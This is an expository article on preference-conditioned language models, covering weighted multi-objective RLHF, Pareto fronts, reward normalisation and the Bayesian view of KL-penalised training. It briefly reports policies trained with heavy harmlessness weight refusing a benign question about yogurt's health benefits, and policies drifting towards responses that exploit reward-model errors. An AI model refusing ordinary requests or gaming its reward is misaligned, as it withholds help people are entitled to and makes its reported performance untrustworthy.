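# Preference-conditioned language models: weighting several objectives to control what a model writes

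## Background: language models as policies with several objectives

A preference-conditioned language model is a single model that takes as input the user's prompt and a set of weights for how much each of several qualities should count. Changing the weights changes how the model writes. Typical qualities are helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and brevity, which often conflict.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow two weights, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and asked it, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed many animals, including deer, ducks and bear, and recommended hunting as a way to get outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and obtain the proper licences. With all the weight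 on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases. The only change was a short instruction before the question, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

An *objective* is a quality that training should increase. Each objective has a weight, and the weights form a *preference vector* w, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. For now, the weights can be read as the relative importance of the objectives.

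### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with making decisions to collect reward, the standard description of such a process is the Markov decision process. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe language models this way in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The *policy*, the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, is the language model itself. The reward is typically zero until the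 response is complete, when the whole response receives a single score.

This decision problem is unusually simple by the standards of the field because each action has a certain result. When a language model chooses the token "deer", "deer" is always the token added to the text. By contrast, a robot that steps forward may slip, and a reservoir operator who holds back water does not know how much rain will fall. Within a single reply, all the randomness comes from the policy's own choices. In a longer conversation, the user's replies are another source of randomness.

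A policy over tokens also gives each complete response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One can therefore treat the whole response as a single action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training methods do this and handle each prompt as a separate one-shot problem. When the reward depends only on the finished text, a given model has the same expected reward whether the action is a token or the whole response. Treating the response as one action makes the theory simpler, but the token-level description matters for methods that intervene while the model is still writing.

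With several objectives, the score at the end becomes a list of scores, one for each objective. A *preference-conditioned policy* is a policy that also takes the weights w as input, so the probability of the next token depends on the prompt, the text so far and the weights.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

Some scores come from fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, and others from a second language model acting as judge. No rule measures helpfulness, so developers usually score it with a *reward model*, a network they train on human comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the human rater preferred that answer. Collecting such judgements is easier than asking people to write ideal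 answers.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten points to every score would not change them, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

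The reward model is the middle stage of what the field knows as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. They then fit the reward model, and finally they train the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The fine-tuned model from the first stage usually serves as the *reference model* in the last one, and training penalises the policy for straying from it. With several objectives, the simplest approach is *linear scalarization*, which replaces the single score by the weighted sum of the separate scores. The goal of training is then

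$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, r_i the score on objective i, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model. With only one objective the sum has a single term, and the formula reduces to ordinary RLHF.

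The first part is the average weighted score of the responses that the policy writes. The second part is the *KL penalty*, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each response has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference model, and the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. If training makes a reply 100 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 4.6. Multiplying this by β, which is 0.2 in Lee and colleagues' settings, gives a penalty of about 0.9 points of reward for that reply. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score at the end.

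The main reason for the penalty is that reward models make mistakes, and a policy that maximises only the score tends to drift towards responses that exploit them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the penalty also serves to keep responses varied and to ensure that the optimisation problem is well posed.

The KL penalty is only a partial safeguard. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward but does not fix the reward, and that some recent large-scale training succeeds without any explicit KL term. Lee and colleagues encountered a flawed reward even though they kept the penalty in their reinforcement learning runs. On one of their datasets, policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits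 of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them lower scores.

In practice, then, "harmlessness" means whatever its reward model scores highly. The same applies to the hunting question, which comes from a different dataset, BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues describe that dataset's prompts as genuinely harmful, so that refusing is correct, but a question about game animals is not the clearest example of a harmful prompt.

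### Dominance and the Pareto front

Once every response has two scores, "better" is no longer a simple matter. Take four possible replies to the hunting question, with invented scores out of ten:

| Reply | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain list of animals | 2 | 9 |
| B: list with legal cautions | 6 | 8 |
| C: refusal | 9 | 1 |
| D: vague reply that names no animal | 5 | 4 |

One reply *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. B dominates D, with scores of 6 and 8 against 5 and 4, so someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose D. None of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from A to B gains four points of harmlessness and loses one of helpfulness. Many people would accept this trade, but the scores alone do not determine which reply is better. The *Pareto front* is the set of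 replies that no other reply dominates, here A, B and C.

A preference vector picks a point on the front. A comes first when all the weight is on helpfulness, and C comes first when it is all on harmlessness. Equal weights give B a weighted score of 7, against 5.5 for A and 5 for C. No choice of weights makes D the winner.

The formal definition applies to policies rather than single responses. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) compare policies by their average result on each objective. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. The distinction between policies and responses matters because a language model draws its responses at random. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 5.5 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness. A policy that always gives B dominates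 this mixed policy, although B dominates neither A nor C.

When two objectives barely conflict, the front is small and changing the weights has little effect. Lee and colleagues measured conflict by scoring responses from a model they had not yet trained on either objective, and counting how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Chance would give 50%. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on about 26% of pairs, so a response that did better on one usually did worse on the other. For summaries of online posts, the reward models for general quality and faithfulness to the post agreed on about 44%. When the researchers used a different quality model for the summaries, their weight-following model produced nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

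### Two research traditions

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning dealt with trade-offs long before they took an interest in language models. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir whose operators must supply irrigation water and also keep the lake from flooding its shores. In such cases, an engineer commonly guesses how to combine the goals into one reward, trains a controller, looks at its behaviour, adjusts the reward and trains again. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the engineer to settle a trade-off that the people who live with the consequences should decide. They also point out that people change their minds, and the engineer then has to start again.

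The alternative is to prepare for every trade-off in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a scenario in which the weights become known only after learning, so the algorithm must return a set of policies containing a best one for every possible w. The most common way to build such a set was to run an ordinary algorithm many times with different weights. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan instead trained one network that takes the weights as an input and covers the whole range. Their opening example was a conversational assistant that should ask follow-up questions when the accuracy of a weather report matters most, and keep its replies short when guiding a driver turn by turn.

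Training a separate language model for each set of objective weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained eleven such *specialists* to cover harmlessness and helpfulness in steps of one tenth, which took 101.94 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Their single preference-conditioned model, trained with extra emphasis on the weights where it performed worst, took 8.95 hours, slightly less than the average specialist. The gap widens quickly with the number of objectives. At the same spacing, three objectives require 66 sets of weights, or roughly 600 hours at the same rate, and four require 286. Each specialist also adds another set of parameters to store.

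Even a developer who wants only one fixed model often needs several expensive training runs to find good weights for the objectives, as *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) observes. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which fits a model to a fixed preference, from controllability, which lets the model's behaviour follow the preference that each user states.

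The second tradition, controllable text generation, addressed a different problem. Language models wrote plausible text, but users could not control what kind. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) built a model that produced short sentences with a chosen sentiment and tense. No dataset was labelled for both, so they trained a separate classifier for each property and used the two together to guide the generator. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a much larger model on text preceded by labels called control codes. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene with the horror code and a satisfied customer's product review with the reviews code.

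An *attribute* is a property of this sort that a user may want to set. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as producing text that meets the requested conditions without losing fluency, coherence or variety. Its conditions include both hard requirements on content and softer ones such as style, sentiment and safety.

Both traditions arrived at a language model with one extra input, and the prefix "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" looks like a control code. The extra input can specify objectives or attributes. With an objective such as helpfulness, more is better, and the reason to accept less is to do better on other objectives. Many attributes have no such direction. Liang and colleagues remark that no absolute standard makes positive text superior to neutral text, and the right sentiment is the one the user asked for.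 Dominance can rank such texts only after someone turns the request into a score, such as each text's distance from the requested level.

If a request for a trade-off between objectives is equivalent to a request for an attribute of the text, a method built for one also works for the other. The two requests can be similar for safety, which research on trade-offs treats as an objective and research on attributes treats as a condition on the text. But a user who asks for a hundred-word reply wants exactly that length, which a weight on length does not express.

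## What a preference vector says, and what it does not

The entries of a preference vector are non-negative and sum to one, so the possible vectors form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two objectives and a triangle for three. Linear scalarization uses the vector only to weight the rewards in a sum, so the vector's meaning is the ranking of responses that this sum produces.

The ranking of responses depends on the ratios of the weights. Under w = (0.8, 0.2), one point of harmlessness is worth as much as four points of helpfulness. Weights of (8, 2) would rank responses in the same order, but they would make the rewards count ten times as much relative to the KL penalty. Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes their scale.

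A weight is thus an exchange rate between points of reward, and changing it can have abrupt effects. Among the four invented replies to the hunting question, ignoring the KL penalty, the plain list (A) has the highest weighted score when the weight on harmlessness is below 0.2, the list with legal cautions (B) between 0.2 and 0.7, and the refusal (C) above 0.7. Moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, but moving it from 0.65 to 0.75 turns an answer into a refusal. At exactly 0.7, B and C tie at 6.6, and the vector does not determine which one the user gets. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that such ties are a general feature of weighted sums and can make a policy switch suddenly as the weights change. They combine the rewards non-linearly to avoid this. In a language model,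 the KL penalty makes the switch more gradual.

### How reinforcement learning made the weights an input

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent learns Q from experience by updating its estimate after each step. If the step gave reward r and led to state s', the agent moves its old estimate towards r plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in s', where γ is a discount factor just below one. With several objectives, r and Q become vectors with one entry per objective.

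In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose weights change while they work. If fuel becomes more expensive, for instance, a faster journey may no longer be worth the extra fuel. Their test problem, Minecart, is a game in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and burns fuel on the way. The weights are the prices of the ores and the fuel. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy, and in one region fuel is so expensive that the cart should collect nothing.

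Their *conditioned network* takes the state and the weights as input and returns a vector Q(s, a, w) for each action. The agent usually takes the action for which the weighted sum w · Q(s, a, w) is highest, with occasional random moves for exploration. During training, the agent stores each step as a record of s, a, r and s'. Because r keeps the objectives separate, a step that the agent took under one set of prices can also teach it about another. For each record, the target for the new estimate is

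$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{*}, w), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'}\; w\cdot Q(s', a', w)$$

The researchers compute this target twice, once for the current weights and once for weights drawn at random from those the agent encountered earlier. Training on the current weights alone could make the network forget how to act under the old ones.

To find the best continuation under w, this update uses only what the network has learned for w, so it can miss better continuations learned under other weights. Suppose that w = (0.8, 0.2) and that the best continuation the network has learned for these weights has the value (3, 3), a weighted sum of 3. While training under equal weights, the network may have found a continuation with the value (4, 2). That continuation has a weighted sum of 3.6 under w, but the update cannot use it.

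The *envelope update* of Yang and colleagues removes this restriction by searching over other weights w' as well as over actions:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{*}, w^{*}), \qquad (a^{*}, w^{*}) = \arg\max_{a',\,w'}\; w\cdot Q(s', a', w')$$

The algorithm still scores every candidate with the weights w, and uses w' only to widen the set of candidates. In the example, the target now builds on (4, 2). Searching over all possible weights is infeasible, so the algorithm searches a random sample. Training begins by fitting the whole vector and gradually shifts to fitting the weighted sum, which pulls more strongly towards better outcomes.

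Yang and colleagues compared the envelope method with the older update of Abels and colleagues. One test used a tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with its own mix of six nutrients and each the best choice for some weights. A single score combined the share of the best leaves an agent found with the share of its finds that were among the best. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the older one 0.914. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope method's average weighted reward was 321, compared with 163 for the older method, although results varied widely between runs. On an easier treasure-hunting task, the two methods performed almost equally well.

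A related idea, *successor features*, applies when the reward is linear in known features of each step, such as distance travelled or coins collected. The agent learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate. Multiplying these totals by any new set of weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under those weights without further learning. If the features are the objectives, the totals are the vector Q for that policy.

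Humans can also judge behaviour under given weights. In Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, each training example consists of two stretches of behaviour, a weight vector and a label for which stretch is better under those weights. The same pair can receive opposite labels under different weights. The researchers fit a vector of rewards to these labels, then apply the envelope update.

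Methods for language models generally keep the preference vector w as an extra input, but they train the token probabilities directly instead of choosing each token by its Q-value. The network then has no built-in weighted sum, so the effect of w depends on what the model learned in training.

### One request, four readings

A developer can train a model to treat "80% harmless, 20% helpful" as weights or as another kind of instruction.

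| Control input | The request in that form | What fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.8, 0.2) | the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| Target scores | harmlessness 80, helpfulness 20 | scores as close as possible to these |
| Direction in reward space | (0.97, 0.24) | the highest reward along that direction |
| Words | "Put safety first, but try to help" | whatever the model takes the words to mean |

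Read as weights, the request means that the model should always give the reply with the highest weighted score. Of the four invented replies, that is C, with 7.4. The request does not mean that 80% of responses should be harmless. A policy that refused 80% of the time and gave the plain list otherwise would average only 6.6. The request also does not mean a harmlessness score of 80 out of 100, since C scores 9 out of 10 on harmlessness.

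A preference vector and a *target score* can lead to different choices. If a new reply, E, scores 9 for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness, it dominates C and ranks higher under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But C is still closer to a target of 8 and 2, missing by one point on each objective, while E overshoots helpfulness by five. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a target score for each objective as input. Lee and colleagues note that such methods also require knowing the range of each reward.

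Target scores can be impossible to reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Perhaps no summary that short can be that helpful, and a model trained on target scores may then behave unpredictably. Weights avoid this problem because at least one of the responses a model can give always has the highest weighted sum.

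In Directional Preference Alignment, Wang and colleagues propose using a *direction* instead, which is a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. The reward is still the weighted sum. Rescaling (0.8, 0.2) gives about (0.97, 0.24), which ranks responses exactly as before. The important change is that entries may be negative. In their main example, (0.8, −0.6), the reward is 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity. Helpfulness and verbosity tend to rise together, so a model that maximises helpfulness becomes wordy even if verbosity has zero weight, and only a negative weight on verbosity counteracts this. Ordinary weights can achieve the same effect if brevity replaces verbosity as the objective, so the gain is more in convenience than in what a user can express.

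The same notation can also have different meanings. He and colleagues use vectors of the same form as w and describe the entries as the importance of each objective. Their training maximises the weighted sum, but it also penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the vector's entries. With (0.8, 0.2), this penalty pulls the average rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2, so the vector is partly a target.

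He and colleagues give the example of a game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, earning one point for each item. Suppose that the two are equally easy. Someone who asks for "80% wood, 20% fish" probably expects four pieces of wood for every fish. Under a weighted sum, however, an hour of gathering wood is worth four times as much as an hour of fishing, so the best policy is to gather only wood. When He and colleagues trained policies on weighted sums, one objective similarly dominated the results, while their own model came close to the requested proportions. They conclude that the weighted sum fails to follow the preferences, but this is true only if the numbers were meant as proportions.

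A model has to interpret a preference described in words. He and colleagues mention tags such as "formality: high" and preferences that a system infers from ordinary prose, both of which they consider easier to understand but less precise than numbers. They suggest that a small translation module could turn a user's instructions into a vector. The prefix that Lee and colleagues use looks like a description in words, but training on the weighted reward makes it work as a set of weights. Without that training, a model would have to infer what "80% harmless" meant.

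### When the rewards have different scales

An exchange rate means little without knowing the currencies. Suppose that two rewards count equally, and someone multiplies the first by 10. The weighted sum becomes

$$0.5\,(10\,r_1) + 0.5\,r_2 \;=\; 5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 \;=\; 5.5\,\big(0.91\,r_1 + 0.09\,r_2\big)$$

If one of two rewards is multiplied by 10, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 act like weights of about 0.91 and 0.09. The weighted sum also gains an overall factor of 5.5, which makes the KL penalty weaker by comparison. In general, if reward i is multiplied by c_i, its effective weight is w_i c_i divided by the sum of w_j c_j over all rewards.

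Rewards can differ in scale without anyone deliberately rescaling them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes training that combines checklist items worth 0 or 1 with a reward model's continuous scores, and warns that the reward with the larger numerical range dominates the raw total. Two reward models can differ in scale even if developers train them the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses get very different scores when nearly all raters agree on which is better, and similar scores when raters are divided. If people agree more about harm than about helpfulness, harmlessness scores will have the larger spread, and harmlessness will have more influence than its weight suggests.

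Developers therefore *normalise* the rewards, usually by subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The ratio of two weights then sets how many standard deviations of one reward count as much as one of the other. Under (0.8, 0.2), a gain of one standard deviation in harmlessness counts as much as a gain of four in helpfulness.

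The standard deviation depends on which responses it is computed from. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026), which trains image and video generators on preference vectors, uses a group of samples for the same prompt and the same weights. This stops any reward from dominating the others, but the exchange rate between rewards now changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the weights are equal and the responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 points in harmlessness and 2 points in helpfulness. One point of harmlessness then counts as much as twenty points of helpfulness. On a prompt where the two standard deviations are swapped, it counts as much as a twentieth of a point of helpfulness. On the first prompt, tiny differences in score between equally harmless answers can decide which one gets the higher combined reward.

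Fixed statistics keep the exchange rate constant. *Quark Medical Alignment* takes them from a large sample of the starting policy's responses, because the spread of the rewards fluctuates sharply early in training. *ORPG* (2026) estimates them on prompts held back for calibration. But the weights are then relative to the spread in one sample, which may no longer match the spread of the policy's rewards as the policy improves.

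Giving an objective the largest weight does not guarantee that the model will prioritise it, even when the rewards are well normalised. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before applying the weights, and reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. In that case, increasing the weight on the hard objective worked less well than making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. *ORPG* does something similar for mathematics problems. Its reward for length compares only correct answers with each other, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. This kind of rule puts one objective before another, which no ratio of weights can express exactly.

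### Where the vector comes from

When training with several rewards, developers usually set the weights once, which *SAW* (2026) describes as standard practice. A preference-conditioned policy lets each user choose them, but choosing well is hard. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask how a user should balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness when seeking advice on a sensitive political topic. The user would also need to know how the developer had normalised the rewards.

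Their alternative is a small network that predicts the weights from the prompt alone. To make its training targets, the researchers take the response that people preferred in comparisons for each prompt, score it with every reward model, and convert the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. If the temperature, which controls how sharply the weights differ, is 1, scores of 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

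The reasoning is that a preferred response already strikes a good balance. But a cake recipe's high harmlessness score would raise the weight on harmlessness even if nobody cared about harm when choosing it. The calculation also depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding three points to every helpfulness score, which makes no difference under the Bradley–Terry model, would change the weights in the example to 0.12 and 0.88. Comparing the preferred response's scores with the rejected one's would avoid both problems, because whatever they share would cancel out.

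In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the weight-proposing network together with the language model. In each round the network proposes weights, the language model writes responses under them, and training continues on the highest-scoring responses. The researchers then adjust the network to move the proposed weights towards the softmax of the reward scores and to make the selected responses more probable under the language model. The second adjustment can steady the training, but weights that raise this probability are not evidence of what a user wants.

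A system can also learn from a user's own choices. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes a few pairs of options, with the user's choice in each, and condenses them into a list of numbers that adjusts the reward model or the language model. The researchers tested the reward model on artificial data with two kinds of users, who disagree on about half of all pairs. With no examples, it predicted 75.2% of choices correctly, about what it would score by guessing on the disputed pairs and getting the rest right. Accuracy rose to 88.2% with three examples and 97.2% with ten. No one has to name the objectives beforehand, but the numbers have no labels, so a user cannot read them as priorities or correct one that is wrong.

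Yang and colleagues recovered labelled weights from a total score alone. They kept a trained policy fixed and searched for the weights under which it scored best on a new task. In the fruit tree, when protein was the only nutrient that counted, the method put 0.96 of the weight on protein after 15 attempts. It was less accurate in a version of Super Mario that rewarded only defeating enemies, where it put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies after 100 attempts.

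A person's choices can narrow their weights to a range, but not to exact values. In the hunting example, someone who always chooses the list with legal cautions could have any weight on harmlessness between 0.2 and 0.7. Only new replies with different scores could narrow this range further, however many times the person chooses among the same four.

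## Why weighting rewards amounts to reweighting text

A preference vector changes what a language model writes by making some responses more probable and others less. When training includes a KL penalty, a short formula gives the ideal probability of every response for any set of weights. Conditioning a text generator on several attributes leads to the same formula under a few assumptions.

### The best policy for given weights

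For a prompt x, let w·r(x, y) be the weighted sum of the rewards of response y. Of all possible policies, the one with the highest average weighted reward after subtracting the KL penalty is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(w\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_w(x)}$$

The normaliser Z_w(x) sums the numerators over all responses so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. If β is 1, one extra point of weighted reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others.

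The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and solving for the weighted reward gives

$$w\cdot r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_w(x)$$

Substituting this into the training goal for an arbitrary policy π makes the reference model cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w\cdot r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z_w(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

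The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π_w. Any other policy's objective value is below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π_w.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. The table shows invented reference probabilities and rewards for these responses, then the best policy for three pairs of weights when β is 1. Each pair lists the weight for helpfulness first.

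| Response | Reference | Helpful | Harmless | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.461 | 0.228 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.320 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.184 | 0.452 |

With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 1, 1.25 and 1, and their exponentials are 2.72, 3.49 and 2.72. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.36, 1.05 and 0.54. Dividing each by their sum, 2.95, gives the probabilities in the table.

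The cautious answer has the highest weighted reward here, but the full answer remains the most probable because it started with a higher probability. A policy that always gave the cautious answer would have an average reward of 1.25 and a KL penalty of 1.20, for a net reward of 0.05. The best policy has a net reward of 1.08. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the cautious answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this outcome distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

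An objective can get worse even when its weight is positive. The reference model's average harmlessness is 0.70, but with a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness it falls to 0.39, because the weighted reward mostly favours the full answer. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) traces such losses to the covariance between an objective's reward and the weighted reward. If responses that score well on the weighted sum tend to score badly on one objective, a small update makes that objective worse. The covariance depends on the responses the policy currently writes, so an objective can improve early in training and get worse later.

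Equal changes in the weights also have unequal effects. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.52 to average helpfulness, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.30. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyses this unevenness for KL-penalised objectives and spaces the weights unequally to compensate.

### The same formula from Bayes' rule

Now suppose that someone wants text with two attributes, a₁ and a₂, such as "helpful" and "harmless". Let p(y) be the probability that a generator writes text y, and p(a₁|y) the probability that a reader who sees y would call it helpful. If the two judgements are independent once the text is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

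$$p(y\mid a_1,a_2)\;\propto\;p(y)\;p(a_1\mid y)\;p(a_2\mid y)$$

To emphasise one attribute more than another, one can raise each attribute probability to a power λ. Because a probability raised to the power λ equals exp(λ log p), the result has the same form as the best policy:

| Conditioning on attributes | Training on rewards |
|---|---|
| probability of the text, p(y) | reference model, π_ref(y\|x) |
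| log attribute probability, log p(aᵢ\|y) | reward, rᵢ(x, y) |
| exponent, λᵢ | weight divided by β, wᵢ/β |

Korbak and colleagues developed the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training for a single reward. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, ideal training produces the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, since maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text, while other methods that fit a target distribution work well. The equations are the same in either framework, but the Bayesian one has the practical advantage of separating the choice of target distribution from the method used to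 approximate it, which can be training or an intervention while the model writes.

Ordinary Bayes' rule corresponds to exponents of one. With two objectives whose weights sum to one, this requires equal weights and a β of 0.5. At the same β, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give exponents of 1.6 and 0.4, and the result is no longer a plain conditional probability. Whole-number exponents can still be interpreted as a number of independent readers. Squaring p(a₁|y) gives the probability that two such readers would both call the text helpful, so a larger exponent is like requiring more readers to approve.

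Weights have no effect on a condition that a text either meets or fails. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The attribute probability is then 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. A preference vector can therefore only trade off qualities that come in degrees or that readers may disagree about.

### Combining specialists

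The formula also shows how to obtain the best policy for any weights from specialists, each trained on one objective. An ideal specialist for objective i has probabilities proportional to π_ref exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist's probabilities to the power wᵢ and multiplying them gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y\mid x)$$

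The last step holds because the weights sum to one. The best policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' distributions over whole responses, rescaled to sum to one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to generate text for new weights without retraining. Applying the same rule one token at a time generally gives a different distribution over responses.

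In the worked example, the specialists and their combinations at equal weights are:

| Response | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Geometric mean, rescaled | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.705 | 0.179 | 0.461 | 0.442 |
| Cautious answer | 0.257 | 0.292 | 0.355 | 0.274 |
| Refusal | 0.038 | 0.529 | 0.184 | 0.284 |

The geometric mean reproduces the earlier column for equal weights. Choosing the specialist by coin toss would give the ordinary average instead. The ordinary average produces more refusals and fewer cautious answers than the geometric mean, because a high probability under one specialist is enough to make a response common. In the geometric mean, a low probability under either specialist makes the response less common.

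### How strongly to steer, and which way

The weights and β affect the best policy only through the exponents wᵢ/β. Doubling every exponent is the same as halving β, and leaves w unchanged. The preference vector thus sets the direction of the change from the reference model, and β sets how far the policy moves in that direction. With equal weights, the example gives:

| β | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal |
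|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.305 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.839 | 0.046 |

When β is 10, the policy barely differs from the reference model, and when β is 0.1, it nearly always gives the response with the highest weighted reward. The full answer and the refusal have equal weighted rewards, so the full answer is two and a half times as probable as the refusal at any β, and only changing the weights can alter that ratio.

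In Bayesian terms, β sets the size of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth, and a strong one to modestly revising prior beliefs. A developer can also adjust the size of the update after training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines specialist models and multiplies their joint change in log-probability by a factor γ. For whole responses, this is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ.

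### Whether rewards behave like log-probabilities

Any reward with an upper limit can be treated as a log-probability after subtracting a large enough constant. Subtracting 2 from the harmlessness rewards in the example and exponentiating gives attribute probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Subtracting 3 instead gives 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37, but the policy is the same. The policy therefore depends only on the ratios between attribute probabilities, and the important question is whether these ratios match people's judgments.

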